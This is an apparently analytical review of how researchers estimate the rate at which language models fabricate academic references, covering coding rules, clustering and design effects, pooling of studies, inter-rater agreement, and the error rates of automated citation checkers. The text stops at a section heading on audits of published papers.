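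In *Accuracy of the references in JIAPS*, Mohta (2008) checked 106 references from an early 2008 issue of an Indian journal of pediatric surgery and found errors in 29, including 22 with wrong coauthor names. If any wrong author counted as fabrication, at least a fifth of these references would be classed as fabricated, even though the issue predates the chatbot era. Mohta classed wrong coauthors as a minor error and a wrong first author as a major one.

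The most recent meta-analysis, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations, meaning places where a paper cites a source for a claim. It found that 16.9% were wrong in some way and 8.0% seriously misrepresented the source. These are unsupported citations, and the reference itself may be correct, so the 16.9% is not a baseline for wrong authors or years. Cochrane's older 38% is still the better baseline for those errors.

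The two kinds of error are easy to confuse. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* quotes the *Lancet* audit's statement that about one in four references in medical journals contains errors. The figure probably comes from *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), which found an error rate of 25.4%. But that paper, too, measured whether sources supported claims.

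The rate fell from 25.4% to 16.9% mainly because the 2025 analysis used a larger denominator. Some of the underlying studies reported only how many references they had checked, but a paper cites each reference about 1.56 times on average. Baethge and Jergas therefore estimated the number of quotations in those studies. When they applied the same method to the 28 studies in their earlier analysis, the rate fell to 17.0%. They found no improvement over time.

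### The case for strict and lenient rules

Some apparent errors aren't errors. *Testing Our Foundations* examined 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the publisher's records. In 229, the published paper had the reference right and the publisher's data had it wrong. Another 188 were acceptable variations. A strict automated rule would have counted many of these references as fabricated.

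The correct year can also be ambiguous, because a paper may appear as a preprint one year and in a journal the next. Rao and Callison-Burch found that 13.4% of the papers they sampled had both a preprint and a published version that they could retrieve. In quantum computing, the figure was 44.8%. A model that gives the preprint's year may be citing a genuine version of the paper.

Partial errors are also easier to fix than fabrications, because an invented paper has no official record to copy from. When Rao and Callison-Burch had the models revise their entries against official records, the share of entirely correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%.

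The best argument for a strict rule is that some partial errors are serious in themselves. Listing an invented coauthor takes credit from the person who did the work, and a wrong DOI can send a reader to an unrelated paper. Invented coauthors also suggest that nobody copied the reference from the paper itself. Under a rule based only on titles, a perfect reference and the eelgrass reference would count as equally good.

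Strict author rules often don't distinguish between kinds of author error. Of the 828 references in *Testing Our Foundations*, 225 had a genuine problem in the author field, and one published taxonomy would class all 225 as hallucinations. By far the most common problem was one or more missing authors. One reference, for example, left out two of a paper's six authors, both from the middle of the list. A tired person could easily make that mistake, but would be very unlikely to add four people who had nothing to do with the paper.

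The researchers counted a reference as hallucinated only if it contained false information and they could find no matching publication. This rule gave their total of 30, while counting every author error would have given at least 225.

The lenient rule seems better for measuring whether a work exists, because it doesn't count ordinary carelessness as invention. Errors in the other fields still matter, but they need their own rate, preferably one that separates invented authors from missing ones.

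### The 88% figure for law

Writers on fabricated references often mention a rate of 88% for law, but this figure does not measure fabricated citations. In *Detecting Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Model Outputs*, for example, Misra and Udandarao (2026) list rates of citation hallucination "as high as 88% in legal contexts", although they later explain that the figure comes from questions about court cases.

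*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) asked four models questions about 5,000 cases from each of three levels of the US federal courts. The researchers could check the answers to nine kinds of question against legal records, including which court decided a case, who wrote the majority opinion, whether the court affirmed or reversed the earlier decision, and whether two cases agreed. They counted a wrong answer as a hallucination. Across these nine kinds of question, GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%.

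Almost none of these errors would belong in a citation study. A model that names the wrong judge has made a factual mistake about a real case. A model that guesses whether a court affirmed or reversed a decision will be wrong half the time, and the models' error rates were close to that.

The 88% also counts Llama 2's denials that real cases exist, which are almost the opposite of the error it supposedly measures. The researchers asked whether each case existed, and all the cases did, so "no" counted as a hallucination. When the prompt included a few sample questions and answers, Llama 2 got every one of these questions wrong. Without the samples, it got between 16% and 30% wrong, depending on the court. If it had done as well with the samples, its overall hallucination rate would have been roughly 11 points lower.

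Two of the questions come closer to testing citations. In the first, Dahl and colleagues gave a model the name of a case and asked for its legal citation, which consists mainly of the volume and page where the opinion appears. GPT-4 was wrong 27% to 73% of the time, depending on the court and prompt, and Llama 2 was wrong 94% to 100% of the time. But the case was always real, so a wrong volume or page is a partial error, much like a wrong DOI. In the second, they asked for any case that a given opinion cites. GPT-4 failed 83% to 96% of the time, but the published rates don't separate invented cases from real ones that the opinion doesn't cite.

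## How sampling and pooling change the rate

Two teams could apply the same coding rule to the same model and still publish different rates because they asked about different topics or averaged the results differently. Many studies also treat every reference as independent, although references from the same response or topic tend to be right or wrong together. A rate based on thousands of references can therefore be much less precise than the sample size suggests.

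### Clustering and the design effect

If a model has learned the literature on a topic, it will probably get most of ten references right, and if it hasn't, it may invent nearly all of them. The tenth reference therefore adds little information to the first nine. Statisticians call this clustering. Pollsters have the same problem if they interview everyone in one household instead of one person in each of several households.

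The design effect measures how much clustering increases the variance of an estimated rate:

*design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ*

Here *m* is the number of references per cluster, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between references in the same cluster. If ρ is 0, references in the same cluster are no more alike than any others, so the design effect is 1 and clustering loses no information. If ρ is 1, the references in a cluster are either all right or all wrong, so a cluster of ten counts as one reference. Dividing the number of references by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent references that would be equally informative.

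In Seifi and Seyfi's neurocritical care test, for example, Grok 4 gave ten references on each of ten topics and fabricated 50 of the 100. It fabricated none on severe pressure inside the skull but nine of ten on each of two other topics. Its rates by topic imply a ρ of about 0.34, so the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.34, or about 4.1, and the 100 references give about as much information as 24 independent ones. This doubles the margin of error, from about 10 percentage points to 20. The same calculation gives a ρ of about 0.21 for GPT-5.3 and about zero for DeepSeek-V3, though ten topics are too few to estimate ρ well.

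The orthopedic study by Bernstein and colleagues also shows signs of clustering. ChatGPT-5 got 49.3% of references entirely right and listed about eight per response. If each reference had been right or wrong independently of the others, only about one of the 350 responses would have been free of errors, but 28 were. Part of the excess may come from short responses, which are easier to get completely right. The fabricated references are less informative about clustering because the median response contained none, which would be expected at a fabrication rate of 7.1% even without clustering.

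### How wide the intervals should be

Topaz and colleagues allowed for clustering in their test of 26 models. They recalculated the fabrication rate 10,000 times, each time using 69 passages drawn at random, with repeats allowed, from the original 69. The middle 95% of the results ran from 50.2% to 60.5%, a margin of about 5.2 points around the overall rate of 55.4%. If all 24,518 responses had been independent, the margin would have been about 0.6 points.

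About 360 independent responses would give the same wider margin. This implies a design effect of about 69 and, with an average of 355 responses per passage, a ρ of about 0.19.

More responses to the same passages would hardly have raised the effective sample size, which cannot exceed the number of clusters divided by ρ (69 ÷ 0.19, or about 363), however large *m* becomes. By the same formula, one response from each model to each passage, 1,794 in all, would have given an effective sample size of roughly 310. Twice as many passages with one response per model would have given about 620, with a seventh of the responses that the team collected.

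Naser calculated intervals from 10,000 random resamples but doesn't say whether the resampling drew topics or individual references. The published widths match what independent references would give. Xu and colleagues give no method for their intervals. Their intervals are about four times as wide as independent references would produce, and they fit a simple formula that uses the number of usable responses as the sample size. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the interval implies a sample of about 1,720, and there were about 1,710 usable responses. For the small ByteDance model, the corresponding figures are about 860 and 855.

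| Test and rate | Items | Margin if items were independent | Published margin | Unit that fits the published margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues, all models, 55.4% | 24,518 responses | 0.6 points | 5.2 points | Passages |
| Naser, Claude Haiku 4.5, 56.8% | 6,834 references | 1.2 points | 1.2 points | References |
| Xu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.1, 14.2% | 27,973 references | 0.4 points | 1.65 points | Responses |

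Counting responses treats each list of 10 to 30 references as one observation, which is a cautious way to handle references from the same list. But it ignores the correlation between lists on the same subject, and each model produced about 44 lists for each of the 40 areas of computer science. The average rates for the 40 areas have a standard deviation of about 13 points. If the areas were a random sample of subjects, the overall rate of 50.3% would have a margin of error of about 4 points, and the 331,809 references would be equivalent to fewer than 600 independent ones. The areas cover all of arXiv's computer science, so they aren't really a sample, but the example papers in the prompts are, and different examples might have given quite different rates.

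Even a modest correlation would matter for Naser's results. At a ρ of 0.1, which is lower than the estimate from the biomedical test, the margin of error for Claude Haiku 4.5 would be about 3.3 points instead of 1.2. Five of the ten models have rates between 45.3% and 49.4%, so their order could easily be due to chance. Naser notes that the intervals of the three best models don't overlap with those of the other seven, but at a ρ of 0.1 the intervals of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick would overlap. That wouldn't prove the two models are equally good, and comparing them topic by topic would be more precise because both answered the same prompts.

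None of these intervals accounts for how the models were chosen. The interval for the biomedical test shows how the rate might have varied if the same 26 models had been tested on similar passages.

### When a significant difference disappears

Clustering can change whether a difference between two rates is statistically significant. In the neurocritical care test, Grok 4 fabricated 50% of its references and GPT-5.3 fabricated 27%. With 100 independent references from each model, a gap this large would have a p-value of about 0.001. Seifi and Seyfi grouped the references into 30 clusters, one for each combination of model and topic, and got a p-value of 0.069, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The gap may well be real, but ten topics aren't enough to establish it.

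Linardon and colleagues did not adjust for clustering in their mental health study. Their chi-squared tests treat all 176 references as independent, but the references come from only six literature reviews, one for each combination of disorder and prompt. The differences between the six reviews imply a ρ of about 0.12, which would make the 176 references worth about 40 independent ones. The margin of error for the overall fabrication rate of 19.9% would then be about 12 percentage points instead of 6.

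That estimate of ρ is rough, and some of the correlation is the difference between disorders that the study set out to find. But a much smaller correlation would still weaken the main result. The test comparing the three disorders gave a chi-squared value of 13.7. A common rough correction divides this value by the design effect, which with a ρ of 0.05 would reduce it to about 5.7, just short of the 5.99 needed for significance. The study also had only one review for each combination, so the effect of the disorder can't be separated from chance variation between responses. Several reviews per prompt would have made it possible to estimate that variation.

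Large effects in large tests are more likely to remain significant after correction for the design effect. Naser reports a chi-squared value of 917.6 for the effect of asking for recent papers. Even a design effect of ten would leave it at about 92, well above the 3.84 needed for significance. The true design effect for this comparison is probably smaller than ten because both wordings used the same topics.

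### Choosing the topics

The choice of topics can change the rate itself, as well as its precision. The average of 19.9% in the mental health study combines 6% for depression with 28% and 29% for the two less familiar disorders. If Linardon and colleagues had left out depression, they would have reported 29%. If they had chosen three disorders as well known as depression, they might have reported a rate close to 6%.

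A single topic can change the rates substantially in a small study. Without the questions about pressure inside the skull, Grok 4's fabrication rate would rise from 50% to 56% and GPT-5.3's would fall from 27% to 22%, widening the gap between them from 23 points to 33.

Famous papers may explain some of these differences. Across 20 research areas, Niimi found that GPT-4.1 was generally more accurate in areas with a concentration of highly cited landmark papers than in newer areas or those where citations were spread over many moderately known works. A researcher who picks well-established topics, perhaps because they're easier to check, will therefore tend to find a lower fabrication rate.

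### Repeating the prompts

Repeated runs show how much a model's answers vary, but they can't replace testing more topics. In the biomedical test, Claude Opus 4.6 got every field right in 54.6% of responses, with an interval from 41.8% to 66.9%. Its hundreds of responses gave about as much information as 60 independent ones, slightly fewer than the number of passages. The repeats seem to have added almost no information, which suggests that the model usually succeeded or failed on the same passages each time. GPT-5.5 came second at 48.1%, with an interval from 39.4% to 57.2%, so its position behind Opus 4.6 is uncertain.

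Chen and colleagues asked each model for references on 50 computer science topics, in lists of three lengths and eight citation styles, and collected about 12,000 references per model. They treated each reference as independent. But asking for APA style instead of MLA style probably doesn't change which papers a model recalls, so the eight styles are much like eight repeats of the same request. If the correlation between references on the same topic (ρ) were 0.1, the 12,000 references would provide about as much information as 480 independent ones.

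Repeating a prompt has little effect on the average rate if researchers count every reference each time it appears. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* found that each tool's rate was generally consistent when the researchers repeated their prompts, at least in short conversations.

The number of runs matters much more if researchers count each title only once, because models repeat real references more often than fabricated ones. In the test by Xu and colleagues, an average of 51% of GPT-5's real references were repeats, compared with 4% of its fabricated ones. Counting each title once per request would raise GPT-5's fabrication rate from 51% to about 67%. More runs would raise the rate further without any change in the model's behavior.

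Removing duplicates across models has a similar effect. Naser could match only 16.5% of the titles that one model gave, but 87.4% of those that two gave and 95.6% of those that three or more gave. A combined list of distinct titles from ten models would therefore overrepresent fabrications.

### Models that list more references

When researchers pool the references from several models, a model that gives longer lists has more influence on the overall fabrication rate. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* checked 152 references from ChatGPT, 103 from DeepSeek and 43 from Claude. A pooled rate from this study would give ChatGPT three and a half times as much weight as Claude.

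The weighting can change a conclusion. Naser counts every reference equally, which gives nearly equal average fabrication rates for open and closed models (41.3% and 42.3%). GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, both closed, had the lowest rates but gave the fewest references, so they have little influence on the closed average. Counting each model equally gives averages of 41.5% for open models and 37.1% for closed ones. Five models of each type are too few to show that closed models fabricate references at a lower rate, but the apparent tie is partly a result of the weighting.

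In Walters and Wilder's study, GPT-4 listed 9.9 works per paper and GPT-3.5 listed 5.3. The pooled fabrication rate for the two models is about 31%, but the average of their separate rates is 36%, because GPT-4, the more accurate model, supplied nearly two thirds of the references. Weighting makes less difference when each model supplies a similar number of references. Giving all 26 models in the biomedical test equal weight lowers the overall rate only from 55.4% to 54.7%.

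### Pooling the early ChatGPT studies

The same problem arises when researchers combine whole studies. Walters and Wilder pooled the 732 references from the six earliest systematic studies of ChatGPT and got a fabrication rate of 51%. Wagner and Ertl-Wagner's radiology study supplied 343 of those references, nearly half. Other reasonable ways to combine the six studies give quite different rates.

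| Method | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|
| Give every reference equal weight | 51% |
| Give every study equal weight | 58% |
| Weight by references, without Wagner and Ertl-Wagner | 39% |
| Weight by references, without Athaluri and colleagues | 62% |

A standard random-effects meta-analysis, which assumes that each study has its own true rate and estimates the average of those rates, also gives about 58%, with a 95% interval from about 34% to 82%. The I² statistic, which estimates how much of the variation between studies goes beyond chance, is about 98%. These calculations treat references as independent, but I² would still be about 94% even if clustering tripled the variance of every study, so the studies clearly did not measure a single underlying rate.

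None of these averages describes what a user would have experienced. Estimating that would require a sample of real requests that matches how often people use each model and ask about each subject and type of question. The early studies instead reflect which specialists happened to test ChatGPT and how many references they had time to check. Doctors produced most of the data, so medicine dominates the averages. Student essays may have been the most common use of ChatGPT for references, but these studies barely covered them.

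Large automated tests have the same limitation. The biomedical test's average includes GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023 and the tiny Ministral 3B alongside recent flagship models. Few people would choose among these models at random, and the rates ranged from 10% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98% for Ministral 3B. Topaz and colleagues say that their combined rates describe the models they tested, not the population of models in use. Xu and colleagues similarly call their rates a controlled baseline.

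### The missing meta-analysis

There seems to be no published meta-analysis of fabrication rates, and so no heterogeneity statistics from one to compare with the I² above. The meta-analyses by Baethge and Jergas cover quotation accuracy instead. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* is a scoping review that maps how studies have defined, detected and measured hallucinations, and it covers much more than references.

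Differing definitions would be a serious obstacle to a meta-analysis. Rao and Callison-Burch note that studies check anywhere from three to more than seven fields, and that some studies classify references into two groups while others use thresholds, weighted scores or several categories. A statistical model can allow for differences between studies, but it can't convert a count of wrong DOIs into a count of nonexistent papers. Analysts would have to recode the original references by one rule, which many studies don't publish enough detail to allow, or combine only studies whose rules already match, which would probably leave very few.

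### Changing models and striking results

Companies can update a hosted model without changing its name, so a rate measured in one month may not apply in the next. No citation study seems to have tested this by running the same prompts on the same named model at regular intervals. Topaz and colleagues collected their responses in April and July 2026, so their data may mix two versions of a model if it was updated in between. Seifi and Seyfi avoided this by running every prompt on March 10, 2026, though their rates apply only to the models as they were that day.

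The concern about selective publication also rests mostly on reasoning rather than direct evidence. A researcher who asks a chatbot for ten references and finds that all ten exist has little reason to write a paper about it. Some early studies, such as the one by Gravel and colleagues, did begin with a striking result. This doesn't make their rate wrong, but if researchers tend to start counting only after they notice a problem, published rates will be too high on average.

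If small studies get published only when their results are striking, they should report higher rates than large ones. The six early studies loosely fit this pattern. From the smallest study to the largest, the rates are 94%, 58%, 69%, 47%, 17% and 64%. But six studies are too few to test for the pattern, and the largest has a higher rate than three of the others.

Some later writers leave out the lowest results when they quote the range. CIDRAP quotes the *Lancet* team's statement that earlier studies put the rate for biomedical references at 30% to 69%, which omits the 17% from Athaluri and colleagues. Rao and Callison-Burch give a range of 18% to 95%, although Xu and colleagues, whom they cite as a source, found a rate as low as 14.2%.

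## How reliable the human raters and automated checkers are

Even a well-chosen sample gives the wrong rate if individual references are misclassified. Human raters sometimes disagree, and software can mistake real works for invented ones or invented works for real ones. A checker that wrongly flags one real reference in a hundred hardly affects a test of a chatbot, but its errors can make up most of the references flagged as fabricated in an audit of published papers.

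### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

When two people code the same references independently, percent agreement is the share of references on which they reach the same verdict. It can be high by chance. If each rater calls 95% of references real, they will agree on about 90% even if they assign their verdicts at random.

Cohen's kappa (κ) allows for this:

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

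A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each verdict.

Suppose two raters code 200 references and agree on 190 of them. Kappa depends heavily on how many of the references are fabricated.

| | About half fabricated | Under 5% fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters say fabricated | 95 | 4 |
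| Both say real | 95 | 186 |
| Only the first says fabricated | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second says fabricated | 5 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 95% | 95% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 91.4% |
| Kappa | 0.90 | 0.42 |

The low kappa in the second case reflects a real problem. Fourteen references were called fabricated by at least one rater, but only four by both. The fabrication rate is therefore 2% if the researchers require both verdicts and 7% if they accept either one. In the first case, the same choice changes the rate only from 47.5% to 52.5%.

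A low kappa doesn't prove that the raters were careless. In the systematic review *Mobile health interventions for African adults with hypertension*, the reviewers had lower kappas when they screened titles and abstracts than when they read full papers. They attributed this partly to how few studies qualified.

### Who checked the references

Studies of fabricated references often omit both percent agreement and kappa. Four of the five studies in the table measured fabrication, while *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) labeled references to test checking software. Three of the five had at least two people check each reference, but none reports either figure.

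| Study | People checking each reference | How the team settled doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | Two, independently | Discussion |
| Linardon and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated |
| Xu and colleagues, published papers | At least two, independently | Two researchers reviewed every "invalid" verdict |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | One, with a second for references that the first could not find | Repeated searches |
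| Shi and colleagues | At least two, independently | Joint review, then exclusion if they still disagreed |

Bhattacharyya and colleagues could have calculated kappa from their two sets of verdicts. The two coders for *Testing Our Foundations* divided the 828 mismatched author lists between them, so kappa could not be calculated. Linardon and colleagues describe their searches in detail, including browsing the journal issue, but do not say how many people did the searching.

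*How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) measured agreement between annotators who classified how citations misrepresent their sources, a harder task than checking whether a cited work exists. Kappa was 0.763 on 15 citations and 0.634 on another 49. With only 15 citations, three disagreements would produce roughly the first kappa, and a fourth would lower it to about 0.68. Raters probably agree more often on whether a work exists, but these figures can't show how much more.

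Excluding disputed references, as Shi and colleagues did, gives cleaner labels but removes the hardest cases. A checker will therefore look somewhat better on their test set than it would in practice.

Two raters can also agree and both be wrong, especially if they search the same databases. Xu and colleagues found one 2018 article on hardware security only in Google Scholar's citation records, with a volume and page number that didn't fit the journal. They counted it as nonexistent, but they suspect that some references like this point to internal or restricted papers. A second search of the same sites would not have shown whether the article exists.

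The instructions to raters matter too. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), an audit of language processing conferences, called a reference hallucinated only if it found no corresponding work, or if at least two key details of a similar work were wrong. It also stopped checking a paper once it had found one such reference. These rules protect authors from false accusations, but they miss some fabrications and can't produce a rate per reference.

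### How a checker makes mistakes

A checker splits each reference into fields, searches databases for a matching record and decides whether the best match is close enough. Its sensitivity is the share of fabricated references it flags, and its specificity is the share of real ones it passes. Errors at any of the three steps can lower either measure.

Splitting the reference is difficult because a PDF stores a bibliography as text scattered over a page, with hyphens and column breaks in awkward places. Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, compared several parsers for their checker, CiteTracer. A rule-based parser got the authors right in 85.6% of references, and having a language model reread the same text raised this to 98.2%. They also tested Hallucinator, an open-source checker, on PDFs. Its results cover only 1,379 of the 2,147 real and hallucinated references used to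 score CiteTracer, presumably because its parser dropped the rest.

No database covers everything, so a failed search is weak evidence of fabrication. *Testing Our Foundations* searched Semantic Scholar for 904 references to computing education venues that had not matched the publisher's own records, and found no match for 239. The whole audit confirmed only 30 hallucinated references, so at least 209 of those 239 failed searches did not lead to a confirmed case.

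Blog posts, software repositories and other non-academic sources usually have no record in these databases, so Li and colleagues put them in a separate category for human review instead of calling them hallucinated. Shortened titles can also make real articles hard to find. One conference paper cited "Twin-systems for explaining ANNs using CBR", and Xu and colleagues found the article only after a long search, because its actual title spells out both abbreviations and adds a long subtitle.

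Databases can also make a false reference look genuine. Google Scholar creates some records from other papers' bibliographies, so an invented work can get a record once somebody cites it. A wrong title can get one the same way. Xu and colleagues found 16 papers that gave the same incorrect title for the machine learning article "AugMix", and Google Scholar listed 220 citations under that title. They traced the probable source to the "cite" button on OpenReview, a site that hosts conference papers and their reviews. To avoid such errors, Shi and colleagues instruct their checker to reject a match if the only evidence is another paper's bibliography.

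### Parsing failures in a 17% rate

İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, used software to check 5,514 references from 50 survey papers on language models and generative AI. The software could not trace 17.0% of the references to any publication, and İlter calls these "phantoms". But İlter attributes most of them to the software's trouble reading PDFs.

| İlter's category | References | Share of all references |
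|---|---|---|
| Valid | 2,259 | 41.0% |
| Real, with a loose title match | 536 | 9.7% |
| Unknown | 1,780 | 32.3% |
| Phantom: parsing failure | 737 | 13.4% |
| Phantom: dead DOI | 154 | 2.8% |
| Phantom: pure invention | 48 | 0.9% |

Parsing failures make up 78.5% of the phantoms. Pure inventions make up 5.1%, or under 1% of all references. Some of the 154 dead DOIs also look like parsing failures, since at least 33 stop partway through, including 29 that end just after the start of a standard arXiv DOI.

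The 0.9% isn't a firm estimate either, because İlter sorted most of the phantoms by similarity score rather than by hand. A reference counted as a parsing failure if its best match scored between 25% and 50%, and as an invention if the match scored lower. The score compares titles letter by letter, and two unrelated English titles can score above 25%, so some of the 737 may well be invented.

İlter found almost no change in the phantom rate over 16 months and concludes that bad citation practices have stabilized. A parser that fails equally often every month would also produce a steady rate. The rate ranged from 0% to 58.8% between papers, which could reflect PDF layout as easily as authors' habits.

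İlter then assumes that 30% of the unknown references don't exist and suggests that the true rate may be 26.7%. This adds an assumed number of fabrications to a total that already consists mostly of parsing failures.

### A month of checking flags

Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by reviewing every flag. Besides testing models, they ran their checker on about 2.2 million references from 56,381 AI and computer security papers. Removing text-extraction errors left 2,530 flagged references, which sixteen research assistants spent about a month reviewing. That is roughly 15 checks per person per working day if each reference was checked twice.

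Review showed that 1,301 of the 2,530 flagged references (51.4%) were valid and 490 (19.4%) were to non-academic sources. The other 739 (29.2%) were invalid: 603 were untraceable and 136 were real works cited with serious errors. Without the review, the reported rate would have been more than three times as high.

They also checked 400 references that the software had passed and found no invalid ones. But when a random sample of *n* items contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 400 references that is 0.75%, or about 16,000 of the 2.2 million.

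The sample can't rule out that the checker missed 16,000 invalid references, more than 20 times the number the team found. To show that it missed fewer than it caught, the team would have needed to examine about 8,900 references the checker had passed and find no errors. Xu and colleagues describe their sample as having a 5% margin of error, which is too wide for the rate in question, about 0.03%.

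Samples of the same size were large enough in their test of models, where about half of the references were fabricated. All 400 accepted references they checked were real, and 392 of the 400 rejected ones were invalid. The other eight were four non-papers, three poorly indexed works and one work from outside the field. Adjusting for these mistakes lowers the overall fabrication rate only from 50.3% to 49.3%. Even if the checker had missed as many fabrications as is consistent with the sample, including them would raise the rate by less than half a percentage point.

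### Language models as checkers

Xu and colleagues also had their 13 models classify 100 references from the audit, 50 valid and 50 invalid, as one or the other. The models were right 38% of the time on average, below the 50% expected from guessing. They flagged 46% of the invalid references and passed 30% of the valid ones. Baidu's ERNIE had the highest score, 56%, because it flagged almost everything, including 44 of the 50 valid references.

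Claude Sonnet 4 scored 27%, which is so low that random guessing would almost never produce it on 100 references. Something about the test must have pushed the models toward wrong answers. The valid references may have been unusually obscure, particularly if the researchers chose them from references their own checker had flagged. The researchers may also have counted unusable replies as wrong.

Newer models did much better when Li and colleagues gave them references in BibTeX format. GPT-5.5 flagged 96.7% of the hallucinated references and 5.9% of the real ones. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 86.9% and 2.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 46.3% and 2.5%. When given PDFs instead, GPT-5.5 flagged 90.0% of the hallucinated references.

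Most of these test references were real works with one altered detail, such as the year, so the results measure how well models spot errors more than how well they spot invented works. The models also had trouble with ambiguous references. Li and colleagues included 271 of these, such as those with an author's nickname or a page number that no database could confirm, and GPT-5.5 called 174 of them hallucinated.

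The CiteAudit benchmark shows how much a checker's performance can depend on the source of the references. Shi and colleagues built one test set from official bibliographic records, some of which they altered, and collected another from real manuscripts. They count a real work with the wrong authors, venue or identifier as fake. The table gives the sensitivity and specificity calculated from their counts. GPTZero is a commercial checker.

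| Checker | Sensitivity, generated set | Sensitivity, real manuscripts | Specificity, generated set | Specificity, real manuscripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 78.4% | 100% | 52.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 74.7% | 6.2% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 75.2% | 85.8% | 85.7% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 72.4% | 82.6% | 53.0% |
| CiteAudit's own system | 97.1% | 95.1% | 96.2% | 94.8% |

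Shi and colleagues argue that their generated errors resemble real ones because GPTZero caught the same share of fakes in both sets. But that comparison leaves out genuine references, and GPTZero did far worse on those from manuscripts than on official records. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the official records but almost half of the genuine references from manuscripts. Some of the gap probably arises because authors abbreviate and leave things out, while official records are tidy. A specificity measured on official records may therefore be much too high for an audit of published papers.

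False alarms were also the main obstacle in the tests reported in *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026). Among 13 tools, the share of valid references wrongly flagged ranged from 4.3% to 70.2%. The tool with the lowest share only looked up DOIs and caught 21.8% of the hallucinated references. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest share and caught 91.1%.

Letting GPT-5.1 make up to five database lookups per reference raised the share of hallucinated references it caught from 83.7% to 96.7%, but it also raised the share of valid references it wrongly flagged from 41.1% to 47.8%. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing. Most models also flagged too many papers newer than their training data.

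In the best combination in these tests, a rule-based tool checked every reference and passed the uncertain ones to Claude Sonnet 4.6. This combination caught 99.0% of fabricated references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of real ones. Kim and colleagues developed the tool alongside the benchmark, so they treat this result as an upper bound. Even with this accuracy, in a literature where 0.3% of references are fabricated, the combination would flag about 12 real references for every fabricated one.

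### Correcting the rate

A checker's flags include the fabricated references it catches and the real ones it wrongly flags:

*observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)*

Rearranging this gives a correction that epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

*true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

Take a checker with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, which is better than most of the tools above.

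| True rate | Observed rate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 38.6% | 98% |
| 0.3% | 1.3% | 22% |

The checker's two kinds of error are small and partly cancel out for a chatbot that fabricates 40% of its references. But in a published literature where only 0.3% of references are fabricated, the observed rate is more than four times the true rate, because the checker wrongly flags some of the many real references.

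The formula can undo this only if the specificity is known very precisely. Suppose the researchers in the second case believe the specificity is 98.7% when it is actually 99%. Their corrected rate comes out slightly below zero. If they believe it is 99.3%, they get 0.6%, twice the true rate. The same mistakes would change the chatbot's corrected rate by only about 0.2 percentage points. Measuring a specificity of 99% to within a tenth of a percentage point takes about 38,000 references known to be real.

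Researchers also can't safely borrow a specificity from another setting. Xu and colleagues checked results by hand and found that, after removing extraction errors, their checker's specificity was about 98% on references from models and 99.9% on references from published papers. Correcting the published-paper results with the 98% figure would give a negative fabrication rate. Reviewing every flag by hand is therefore more practical in an audit, because it removes the false alarms and leaves only the missed fabrications to estimate.

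The formula also fails if sensitivity and specificity add up to 100% or less. In Xu and colleagues' test of models as judges, average sensitivity and average specificity add up to 76%, so the judges flagged a larger share of valid references than of invalid ones.

### Naser's 41.7%, corrected

Low enough specificity can distort high rates too. Naser's strict threshold of 80 gave a rate of 41.7%, but validation by GPT-4.1-mini suggests that only about 17% of the references were not real. The 17% estimate weights the results from each sample of 75 by the size of the group it came from.

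| Match score | References | Judged real in the sample | Estimated number not real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | 40,529 | 75 of 75 | 0 |
| 65 to 79 | 16,939 | 71 of 75 | about 900 |
| Below 65 | 12,089 | 8 of 75 | about 10,800 |
| All | 69,557 | | about 11,700 (17%) |

By these estimates, the strict threshold had a sensitivity close to 100% but a specificity of only about 70%. Putting those values into the formula gives the same 17%. The looser threshold of 65 had a sensitivity of about 92% and a specificity of about 98%. Its uncorrected rate, 17.4%, is close to the corrected one because the fabrications it missed roughly offset the real works it wrongly flagged.

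With only 75 references sampled per group, the corrected rate could plausibly be between 15% and 19%. The top group's sample contained no fabrications, but up to about 4% of that whole group could still be fabricated, which could raise the corrected rate to about 21%.

The strict rates are too high because they count real references as hallucinated. Eight references in the lowest group were real. The middle group adds more to the error, because the strict threshold counts it as hallucinated too and nearly all of the references sampled there were real. Naser wrongly cites the eight real references as evidence that the strict rates are "conservative estimates of true hallucination", but correctly calls the same rates "upper bounds" later in the paper.

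This correction's weakness is that the validator was itself a language model, and Naser reports no human check of its verdicts. If the model were wrong about half of the 71 references it accepted in the middle group, the corrected rate would rise to about 28%. The rate would return to 41.7% only if the model were wrong about all 71 and about the eight in the lowest group. A person could settle most of the question by looking up a few hundred references from the middle group.

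## Audits of references in published papers

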